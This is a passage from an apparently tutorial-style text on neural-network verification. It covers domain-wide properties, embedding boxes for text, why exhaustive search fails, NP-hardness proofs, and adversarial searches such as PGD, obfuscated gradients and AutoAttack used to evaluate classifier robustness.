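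A program can also compute a robust radius, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a certificate, for each new input as it arrives. But a new input has no label, so the certificate only guarantees that the network's answer stays the same within that radius, and a wrong answer can have a large certificate.

Another approach is to choose better regions. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs into clusters, splitting any with mixed labels until each cluster has only one label. It then verifies a region around each cluster's centre, using the data to set the region's size instead of a fixed ε. This still relies on the second premise, because it assumes that the unlabelled points in a region share its label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail near a cluster's edge, where there are few examples.

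### Properties of a whole domain

Requiring robustness everywhere, so that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, fails at legitimate boundaries between classes, as Gopinath and colleagues point out. With ε = 8/255, for example, we can turn any picture into any other in 32 steps, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 per step. If no step may change the label, every picture must have the same label.

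Katz and colleagues propose a weaker version that limits how much any score may change between two nearby inputs. This permits boundaries between classes, but the limit can't be too small, because a score that goes from 0 to 1 over 32 steps must change by at least 1/32 in some step. Checking this property takes two copies of the network, as with other properties of pairs. Many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout a small ball, which simplifies the search, but far fewer do over a whole domain. In 2017 their program could check local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but the domain-wide version only for networks with a few dozen.

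Domain-wide properties are more practical when the specification comes from somewhere other than labelled examples. The cersyve benchmark, which is still part of the competition in Ladner and colleagues, is a good example. It covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of a system. For each task, a network called a safety certificate gives every state a value, and these values mark some states as safe to be in. The verifier has to prove two things:

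- **Constraint satisfaction:** every marked state obeys the task's safety constraints.
- **Forward invariance:** from a marked state, the controller never takes the system to an unmarked one.

If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe at every later step. The input region is the entire state space, with lower and upper bounds on each number. The safety constraints and the equations of motion determine what is required in every state, so there is no ε, no label and no space between balls. The developers build these equations and the controller into the network so that a standard verifier can process the whole thing as one function.

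The proof covers only the modelled motion, and a real machine may move differently. A certificate that marks no states satisfies both conditions vacuously, so someone has to check that the marked set is large enough to be useful. The networks are also small, with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes high-dimensional systems as a remaining challenge for this kind of work.

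*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) calls the ACAS Xu properties global because their boxes aren't centred on data points, but the developers of cersyve count ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that cover only part of the state space. Both descriptions are accurate, so checking which inputs a property covers is safer than relying on the word "global".

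### Boxes around sentences

A picture can be changed slightly by adjusting its brightness, but a sentence has no comparable quantity to adjust. To apply a verifier to text, researchers first convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

The safeNLP benchmark, also described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses two datasets. One contains questions in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. Its developers built each box in four steps:

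1. Take a sentence from the class that the network must recognise.
2. Generate variants that should keep its meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert the variants into embeddings of 30 numbers each.
4. For each of the 30 numbers, take the lowest and highest value among the variants as the sides of the box.

The property is that a small classifier with 128 ReLUs assigns every point in the box to the right class. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems with a time limit of 20 seconds each, which adds up to the six hours the competition allows.

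These boxes fit the data better than balls of a fixed radius. Flinkow and colleagues note that a ball around one sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence, so a proof about the ball would cover only that sentence. The safeNLP boxes are built to contain all the variants, but they also contain many other points. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and three variants had the embeddings (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Its corner (0.3, 0.5) may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning, while a good paraphrase at (0.31, 0.3) would be outside. With 30 numbers, a box has more than a billion corners but contains only a handful of known sentences.

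If a verifier returns UNSAT for one of these boxes, the classifier gives the right class to every sentence whose embedding falls inside it, including sentences nobody has written yet. We can check whether a given sentence is inside by computing its embedding and comparing 30 numbers with their bounds. The proof doesn't establish which sentences fall inside, or that every paraphrase does. It also covers only the small classifier. If the language model gives a robot question an unusual embedding, the classifier may miss the question without contradicting the proof. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch between sentences and regions of numbers the embedding gap.

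A SAT answer is also weaker for text than for images. The counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and running the classifier on it confirms that the property doesn't hold for the whole box. But there may be no sentence with that embedding, so the classifier could still recognise every rewording of the question, which is what people care about.

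## Why trying every input does not work

The most direct way to search a whole box of inputs is to run the network on every one. Another is to run it on a grid of inputs and bound the margin at the points between them. A third is to go through the network's linear regions one by one and solve each exactly. All three work on small problems, but the number of cases usually grows very quickly as the network gets more inputs or more ReLUs.

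### Every point in the box

A box contains infinitely many points, but a computer can store only finitely many of them. The colour image from the previous section has 3,072 brightness values, with ε = 8/255. In an 8-bit file, each value can rise or fall by up to eight steps, so it has 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). The box therefore contains about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ images per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

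Shrinking the box doesn't help much. Even at ε = 1/255, each value has three settings, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. The count becomes manageable only if very few values may change. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems that includes changes to a single pixel of a large photograph. A pixel has three 8-bit colour values, so it has at most 256³ (about 17 million) versions, and a computer can try them all. This covers every 8-bit image the query allows, but the formal query also includes the brightness values in between.

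The same is true of a network with a single 32-bit input. The input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so at a million runs per second we can check them all in a little over an hour. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) trained 16 networks to imitate a curve. They ran each network on every 32-bit number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion inputs, and found where its error was largest. They then wrote three true and three false claims about a short interval around that point and used them to test verifiers. Running every input also accounts for the rounding errors in the actual program, which many verifiers ignore.

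Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 585 years. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which at 32 bits each have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸.

### A grid and a limit on how fast the margin changes

We don't need to try every point if we know how fast the margin can change. Suppose the limit L from Lipschitz robustness applies between any two points in the box, so moving each input by at most r changes the margin by at most L·r. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant.

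Now divide the box into k equal cells along each axis. Each cell has sides of length 2ε/k, so no point in it is further than ε/k from its centre c. Every point x in the cell then satisfies

m(x) ≥ m(c) − L·ε/k.

If m(c) is greater than L·ε/k, the margin is positive throughout the cell, so a single run of the network proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If m(c) is 0 or less, c is a counterexample. If m(c) is positive but at most L·ε/k, the cell is undecided and requires a finer grid.

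In the two-input network, moving both inputs by at most r changes what each of the two units receives by at most 2r, so L = 4 is an easy bound. With ε = 0.7 and four cells per axis, there are 16 cells, whose centres have coordinates ±0.175 and ±0.525. The lowest margin at any centre is 1.8 − 2 × 0.525 = 0.75. This exceeds the required 4 × 0.7/4 = 0.7, so 16 runs prove the property. Three cells per axis would not be enough, because the lowest margin at a centre would be about 0.87, below the required 0.93.

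If the lowest margin in the box is a positive number μ, the method succeeds once k is greater than L·ε/μ. If the lowest margin is negative, a fine enough grid always includes a centre that violates the property. The search may go on forever only if the lowest margin is exactly 0.

Dividing each input's range into k intervals gives kⁿ cells for n inputs. With four intervals per input, checking one point in each cell takes 16 points for two inputs, 1,024 for five, and about 10⁴⁷² for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture. Even two intervals per input would take about 10²³⁶ points for that picture.

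A smaller valid value of L can greatly reduce the number of cells needed. The bound of 4 assumes that both units can change by 2r in the same direction, but raising x2 raises one unit's input and lowers the other's. The true constant is 2. With L = 2, one cell is enough, because the margin at the centre is 1.8, which exceeds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. One cell per axis means checking a single point in any number of dimensions, so a network with a small known constant is easy to verify around an input with a large margin.

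But the constant is hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Multiplying together bounds for the separate layers quickly gives an upper bound, but it can be far too large. Developers can avoid the difficulty by choosing an architecture that keeps the constant small, and Manino and colleagues include such networks among their test problems.

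### Searching in fixed steps

Before such bounds were common, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) proposed a finite search that relies on a different assumption. Its program, DLV, starts from an image and applies small changes called manipulations, each of which raises or lowers some of the chosen coordinates by a fixed step. DLV explores every possible sequence of manipulations, following each one until it leaves the region. The boxes between successive points have to cover the whole region. If the label never changes, DLV reports that the network is safe in that region.

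This conclusion is justified only if the manipulations are minimal, which means that no point between the start and end of a step has a label different from both. For example, in the network from the first section, which has a narrow dip near x = 0.55, a step from 0.5 to 0.6 starts and ends at points where the network behaves well but skips the failure between them. Huang and colleagues prove that a search with minimal manipulations finds a misclassification if one exists, but they acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations isn't practical.

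Digital images have a natural smallest step, because an 8-bit image cannot store a value between two neighbouring brightness levels. Searching in these steps would be exhaustive for stored images, but Huang and colleagues call it impractical. For our colour image, it would again mean checking 10³⁷⁸⁰ possibilities.

DLV uses several shortcuts to make the search feasible. It picks a limited number of coordinates, preferring those whose values are furthest from the layer's average. It also divides them into groups, called features, and assumes that the features are independent. If there are 30 coordinates with two options each, searching them together means checking about a billion cases, while searching three separate groups of ten means checking 3 × 1,024 = 3,072. But if two features interact, the search could miss a violation that requires changing both in a particular way.

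Katz and colleagues object in *Reluplex* that an UNSAT answer from this method assumes that the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. The Lipschitz argument needs no such assumption, because its bound covers the points between the centres. Another way to cover those points is to use the exact formula that the network follows in each part of the box.

### Every linear region

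As long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. Finding the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). We can therefore verify a network by solving one linear program for each linear region in the box and taking the lowest result.

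In the two-input network, the units switch along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. These are the diagonals of the box, so they cut it into four triangles. With x1 drawn from left to right and x2 upwards, the triangles are:

| Triangle | Active units | Margin in the triangle | Lowest margin | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both | 1.8 − 2·x1 | 1.8 − 2ε | The whole right edge |
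| Top | First only | 1.8 − x1 − x2 | 1.8 − 2ε | The corner (ε, ε) |
| Bottom | Second only | 1.8 − x1 + x2 | 1.8 − 2ε | The corner (ε, −ε) |
| Left | Neither | 1.8 | 1.8 | Everywhere |

At ε = 0.7 the four minima are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.8. All are positive, so solving four small linear programs proves the property for all of the infinitely many points in the box. For any ε above 0, the lowest margin in the box is 1.8 − 2ε, which agrees with the earlier calculation. If the lowest margin is 0 or less, the linear program returns a counterexample with that margin. The triangles can share edges because the formulas on both sides of an edge give the same margin there.

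With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns can't occur, though. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so three units in one layer with two inputs can never show all eight patterns. In general, n units in a single hidden layer with d inputs produce at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

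regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For 300 units this is 45,151 regions with two inputs and about 20 billion with five. With 300 or more inputs it reaches the full 2³⁰⁰.

A program can find the possible patterns without testing all 2ⁿ. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this fact to show that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of units. It obtains a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which combine a list of linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. In both cases, the time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The competition includes two-level lattice networks with two inputs and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, up to 67 million parameters.

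For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that works through the layers in order. It first divides the input space along the lines (hyperplanes, with more than two inputs) where the first layer's units switch. The first layer is linear within each region, so the algorithm can find where the second layer's units switch and divide the region again. It repeats this through the last hidden layer, then solves one linear program per region for each output constraint. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, this takes roughly n^(h·d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

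An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, and each layer can cut a five-dimensional piece into at most about 2.4 million smaller ones. Six layers therefore give at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to check one by one.

Depth can create many linear regions even when a network has one input variable. A layer of two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that each half maps onto the whole interval. Each such layer doubles the number of linear regions, so thirty layers, with 60 ReLUs in total, can produce more than a billion.

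### A logic problem inside a network

Listing this many cases is slow, but a cleverer algorithm might find the lowest margin without going through the regions. However, Katz and colleagues prove in an appendix to *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any algorithm is fast on all of them.

The proof starts from a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each variable is either true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

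Katz and colleagues translate any such formula into a network and a query. The query is SAT exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. The translation uses one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. A negated variable "not c" becomes 1 − c. The formula is true when every clause gives 1.

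The input region of a query is a box, so the variables can take any value between 0 and 1, and intermediate values can cheat. For example, suppose one clause is "a or a or a" and the other is "not a or not a or not a". No assignment satisfies both, but a = 0.5 makes both expressions equal to 1. The network therefore needs a second part that rejects such values. Manino and colleagues use

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

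The function min(x, 1 − x) equals x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − x after that. On the interval from 0 to 1, it is 0 only at the two ends, so requiring it to be 0 forces x to be 0 or 1.

Manino and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof, which used a different expression here. Katz and colleagues required ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to be at most δ, where δ is a tiny number, and intended this to keep x close to 0 or 1. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, including 0.5, where the sum is 0. Using x − ReLU(2x − 1) instead repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

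We can also put the whole construction into the form of a margin:

m = (sum of ReLU(1 − a − b − c) over all clauses) + (sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables).

No term in either sum is negative in the box, so the margin is 0 at the satisfying assignments and positive everywhere else. The claim "m > 0 for every input in the box" is therefore true if and only if the formula can't be satisfied. For a formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses, a network with one hidden layer of 700 ReLUs is enough.

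To be NP-complete, the problem must be NP-hard, and a SAT answer must be quick to check. Katz and colleagues justify the second condition by running the network on the counterexample. This argument also has a gap, because an input is a list of real numbers, and writing one down might take an enormous number of digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing an input requires a limit on its length. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a polynomial limit is always enough. No comparable guarantee is known for UNSAT answers, and most computer scientists doubt that short, easily checked proofs exist for all of them.

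The 2021 paper shows that verification remains NP-hard even when the network has a single hidden layer and very limited choices of weights, and the specification is simple. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's highest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

### Networks with few inputs

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input for each variable in the formula, so it doesn't settle whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. Verifying deep networks is hard even with one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) stores a whole assignment in the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 means true and the digit 3 means false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. The proof restricts the input to numbers of this kind. Froese and colleagues show that verification with one real-valued input is NP-hard even without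 this restriction, if the number of layers can grow.

This doesn't contradict the complete check of 4.3 billion inputs. The proof stores all the formula's variables in the digits of the input, so it needs numbers whose length grows with the formula. A 32-bit number has room for only about twelve digits in base 4.

For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm that lists all regions runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, but the exponent of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues ask whether another algorithm could avoid this growth. They use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis rules out solving 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^√v, for example.

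The proof by Froese and colleagues translates a problem about graphs into a network with one hidden layer. The graph has nodes in k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The network has one input for each colour, whose value indicates which node to choose. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, which means the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. With the numbers 1, 2 and 4, for instance, a sum of 6 can only come from 2 and 4. The network's highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable choice exists, and at least 1 lower if none does.

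The number of inputs is k, so a verification algorithm whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than the number of inputs would also solve the graph problem faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify all networks with a fixed number of layers in a time like n^√d, where d is the number of inputs. Listing the regions is essentially optimal in this sense. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller constant in the exponent, though, and taking n^(d/10) steps instead of n^d would be a huge improvement in practice.

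Under a weaker assumption, Froese and colleagues also rule out running times such as 2^d·n³, where the number of inputs, d, affects only the factor 2^d. Algorithms with running times of this kind do exist for some other questions about the same networks, such as whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output.

### What this means for trained networks

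All these theorems concern the worst case. If the assumptions behind them are right, any verifier will be slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the networks people train. The weights in the proofs encode logic formulas and graphs, and we have no reason to expect training to produce such weights. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Later solvers also skip most cases, using methods described below.

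The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, Relusplitter, that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It replaces units that never switch with units that do. For example, a unit whose input z is always between 1 and 3 outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs switch at z = 2.

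The competition also includes SAT ReLU, a set of problems built from 3-SAT formulas. It has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables. It is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance. To produce a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues pick an assignment and add random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replace some clause C with the two clauses "C or y" and "C or not y". Anyone who knows the order of these replacements can undo them and recover the contradiction in a few steps. Unsatisfiable formulas made this way therefore always have a short proof, so success on them doesn't show that a verifier can handle the hardest formulas.

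Six image classifiers described by Ladner and colleagues provide better evidence about trained networks. The classifiers' developer trained them to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5 percent). The timeout rate ranged from 1.3 percent for two of the networks to 14.3 percent for a wide network at ε = 2/255.

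The overall figure makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because it includes images that the network already misclassifies. Each of these is an immediate counterexample and takes almost no work. The wide network classified 85.37 percent of its images correctly, and the verifier timed out on about 17 percent of those. The verifier proved robustness for 60.28 percent of all the images, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent.

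A timeout doesn't prove that a query is inherently hard, because a better algorithm might solve it in seconds. The successes also don't show that larger networks, or networks trained only for accuracy, would be as easy to verify. For now, how hard verification is for trained networks is mostly an experimental question, and the answer changes as solvers and training methods improve.

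## Searches that can find a violation but cannot rule one out

When a proof would take too long, we can look for a counterexample by running the network on some inputs in the region. Boetius and colleagues call a program that does this a falsifier. It can return SAT but never UNSAT, which makes it an incomplete search. If it finds no violation, the lowest margin in the region may still be anywhere below the smallest value found.

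Such searches are often very fast when a violation exists. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio added one to a complete verifier. The verifier then found every violation in their experiments in under a second, while comparable programs ran for an hour on several of them without an answer.

### Random sampling

The simplest search draws each coordinate at random from its interval, computes the margin at that point, and repeats. In the two-input network at ε = 1, where violations fill 5.25 percent of the box, the probability that all samples miss them is 58 percent for ten independent samples and about 0.5 percent for a hundred.

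Usually we don't know the violating share and want to infer it from the samples. The earlier formula gives confidence 1 − Rⁿ after n clean samples. At 95 percent confidence, the violating share is below about 3/n, because with a share of 3/n, all n samples would pass with a probability of at most e⁻³, or just under 5 percent. A thousand clean samples give a bound of 0.3 percent, and a million give 3 in a million.

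The bound never reaches 0. At ε = 0.7 the two-input network has the property, so every sample passes. At ε = 0.91 it doesn't, but violations fill only 0.55 percent of the box, so a hundred samples all pass with probability 57 percent. We therefore can't tell from a hundred passes whether the network has the property.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Uniform samples from a box around a photograph change every pixel independently, whereas a smudge on the lens darkens neighbouring pixels together. A violation could therefore be rare in the box but common in use, or the other way round.

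### One step along the gradient

Random sampling doesn't use how the margin changes from point to point. The gradient ∇m(x) is the list of the margin's slopes at x, one for each input. A program can compute all of them in one backward pass through the network, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, at the centre c of the box:

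x = c − ε·sgn(∇m(c)).

The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each coordinate therefore moves to the end of its interval that should lower the margin, judging by the slope at the centre. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the formula with a plus sign in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* because they raise a loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong, instead of lowering the margin.

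If the margin is a linear function, this one step reaches the lowest point in the box. For example, take a colour image with 3,072 brightness values. Suppose the margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of those values, where every weight is 1 or −1, and equals 10 at the centre of the box. With ε = 8/255, moving every value by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by about 96, so the step finds a violation. At a random point in the box, most of the changes cancel and the margin typically moves by about 1. The chance that a random point lowers it by at least 10 is less than 1 in 10²¹. At a million samples per second, finding a violation this way would take more than 100 million years on average.

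Trained networks aren't linear, so the slope at the starting point can poorly predict the margin on the other side of the box. In the two-input network at ε = 1, a search might start at (−0.3, 0.6), where only the first unit is active and the margin is 1.5. Raising either input lowers the margin, so a step of size 1 leads to (0.7, 1.6), which is outside the box. Moving x2 back to 1 gives (0.7, 1), where the margin is 0.1, so the search comes close to a violation in one step but doesn't reach it.

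### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one. For an L-infinity ball, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α·sgn(∇m(xₜ))),

where α is the step size. The procedure is:

1. Choose a starting point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin there.
3. Move each coordinate by α in the direction that lowers the margin, leaving it alone if its slope is 0.
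4. Clip the result: set any coordinate below cᵢ − ε to cᵢ − ε, and any coordinate above cᵢ + ε to cᵢ + ε.
5. Stop if the margin is 0 or less. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

Clipping is the "projection" in the name. It is trivial to compute on a box because each coordinate has its own limits. For images, the program also keeps every brightness value between 0 and 1.

From the same starting point as before, with α = 0.25, PGD finds a violation in five steps:

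| Step | x1 | x2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 (clipped from 1.1) | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.15 |

The step size affects whether the search finds a violation. With α = 0.01, five steps would have lowered the margin only from 1.5 to 1.4, and someone who stopped there would have reported no violation.

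### Random restarts

In the two-input network, PGD fails to find a violation if it starts at the centre of the box, (0, 0). Both units receive exactly 0 there, and ReLU has no well-defined slope at 0. Common software takes the slope to be 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and PGD never moves. If the software used a slope of 1, the gradient would be (−2, 0) and the one-step method would reach the violation at (1, 0).

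A random starting point avoids the kink but can still stall. In the left triangle, which covers a quarter of the box, both units are inactive and the margin is 1.8 everywhere, so the gradient is zero. From the other three triangles, PGD always reaches a violation, and with α = 0.25 it needs at most eight steps. PGD from a random start therefore succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a single step of size 1. The probability that k independent restarts of PGD all fail is 0.25ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for five restarts and 1 in a million for ten.

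PGD also works better than sampling when violations are rare. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.91 cuts the share of the box that violates the property to about a tenth, but PGD still reaches a violation from three quarters of the starting points, because the slopes point towards the right-hand edge across most of the box.

We know the figure of 0.25 only because we know the network's formula. For an ordinary network, k failed restarts give the same kind of bound as k clean samples. We can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/k of the starting points lead to a violation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers filtered the competition problems with ε = 1/255 by running PGD from 1,000 starting points on each image, with 100 steps per run. For any image that remained, fewer than about 0.3 percent of starting points are likely to lead to a violation with that method. The developers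 say only that they have "mostly" excluded images with counterexamples, and a search like this cannot support a stronger claim.

In a much larger test, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For each image, the runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. From this and other experiments, they conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would find much worse points than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. A narrow dip like the one in the first section is a simple case, because the gradient is unaffected by it unless a run happens to start or step inside it.

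### Rare violations and deliberate attackers

If inputs arrive at random, it may be acceptable for a tiny share of them to violate the property. For example, if one input in a billion causes a failure, a system that processes a million inputs per day will fail about once every three years.

But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Someone who knows a violating input can submit it every time, which makes the failure rate 100 percent whatever share of the box the violations fill. In the linear example above, violations fill less than 10⁻²¹ of the box, so random testing would almost certainly miss them, yet a single gradient step finds one. Making violations rarer therefore doesn't necessarily make them harder to find. A system is safe from an attacker only if no violation exists or if every search the attacker could feasibly run fails to find one. The second condition is hard to establish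 because we would have to know about every search someone might try.

### Networks that hide their gradients

PGD fails when the gradient is useless, even if the network has many violations. Suppose a developer rounds both inputs of the two-input network to the nearest 0.1 before the first layer. The margin now changes in small jumps and is flat between them, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and PGD stalls from almost every starting point. The input (1, 0) is still a violation, because it rounds to itself and its margin is still −0.2, but PGD's results make the network look far more robust than before.

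Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this was a common problem. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which came from one of three causes:

- The defence included a step like rounding, with no useful slope.
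- The defence changed the input or the network at random, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next.
- The defence applied a network many times in a row, which made the gradients vanishingly small or enormous.

Athalye and colleagues have a remedy for each cause. For a rounding step, they run the network normally but compute the gradient as if the step had left its input unchanged. In the rounded two-input network, this restores roughly the original slopes, and PGD again finds violations from most starting points. For random defences, they average the gradient over many runs. For repeated computations, they search over other variables whose gradients are usable. These methods reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences that relied on hidden gradients to between 0 and 9 percent, and that of the seventh to 55 percent. Two other defences did not rely on hidden gradients.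 One was adversarial training with PGD, which Mądry and colleagues had proposed, and the new attacks did not contradict the claims made for it.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack fails on some inputs even when it may change them without limit.
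- Random sampling finds violations where gradient methods find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each of the five signs comes from comparing one search with another that should be weaker, or with a case where violations must exist. The signs can show that a search is failing, but their absence doesn't prove that gradients aren't hidden, though other researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of hidden gradients, so they can't serve as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning when they published the list.

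### Stronger standard attacks

Part of the problem was that researchers tested their own defences, with step sizes and other settings they had chosen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four searches that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step size and halve it when progress slows, each time returning to the best point found so far. The third looks for the nearest input with a different label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

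The two versions of PGD differ in the function whose gradient they follow. The first uses the cross-entropy loss, as many attacks do, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the right label. If the right label's score is 200 above the others, their probabilities are around 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores them as 0 and the gradient becomes exactly 0. Dividing all the scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any decision. The second version therefore uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, a ratio that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant.

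This choice can decide the result. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no violation. For one defence, it was 89.48 percent with the first version of PGD and 0 percent with the second. The defence's own paper had reported 31.4 percent. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks they tested that had no random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The original papers had missed these violations, although some had tried to follow published guidelines for testing.

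The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks fell much less under AutoAttack, from 47.04 to 44.04 percent for their photograph classifier and from 89.62 to 88.50 percent for their digit classifier. This somewhat supports their conjecture. But on the digit classifier, the search without gradients lowered accuracy more than either version of PGD did (88.56 against 90.57 percent), so the gradient methods had missed violations that random changes could find.

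Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and only a proof can supply a lower bound. The developers of one digit classifier in the comparison had reported 96.38 percent. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96 percent, and a verifier had proven that the true figure was at least 93.32 percent, so no future attack can lower the result by more than 0.64 points. For the other networks, nobody knew how much further a better attack might lower the accuracy, and Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists the AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy that any attack is known to have reached.

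More recent evaluations still run into hidden gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read marks on voting ballots. Two of them gave gradients of exactly 0 during attacks, much like PGD at the centre of our box, but here the cause was rounding. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded the probability of one answer to 1 and the other to 0. A modified version of Croce and Hein's ratio solved the problem.

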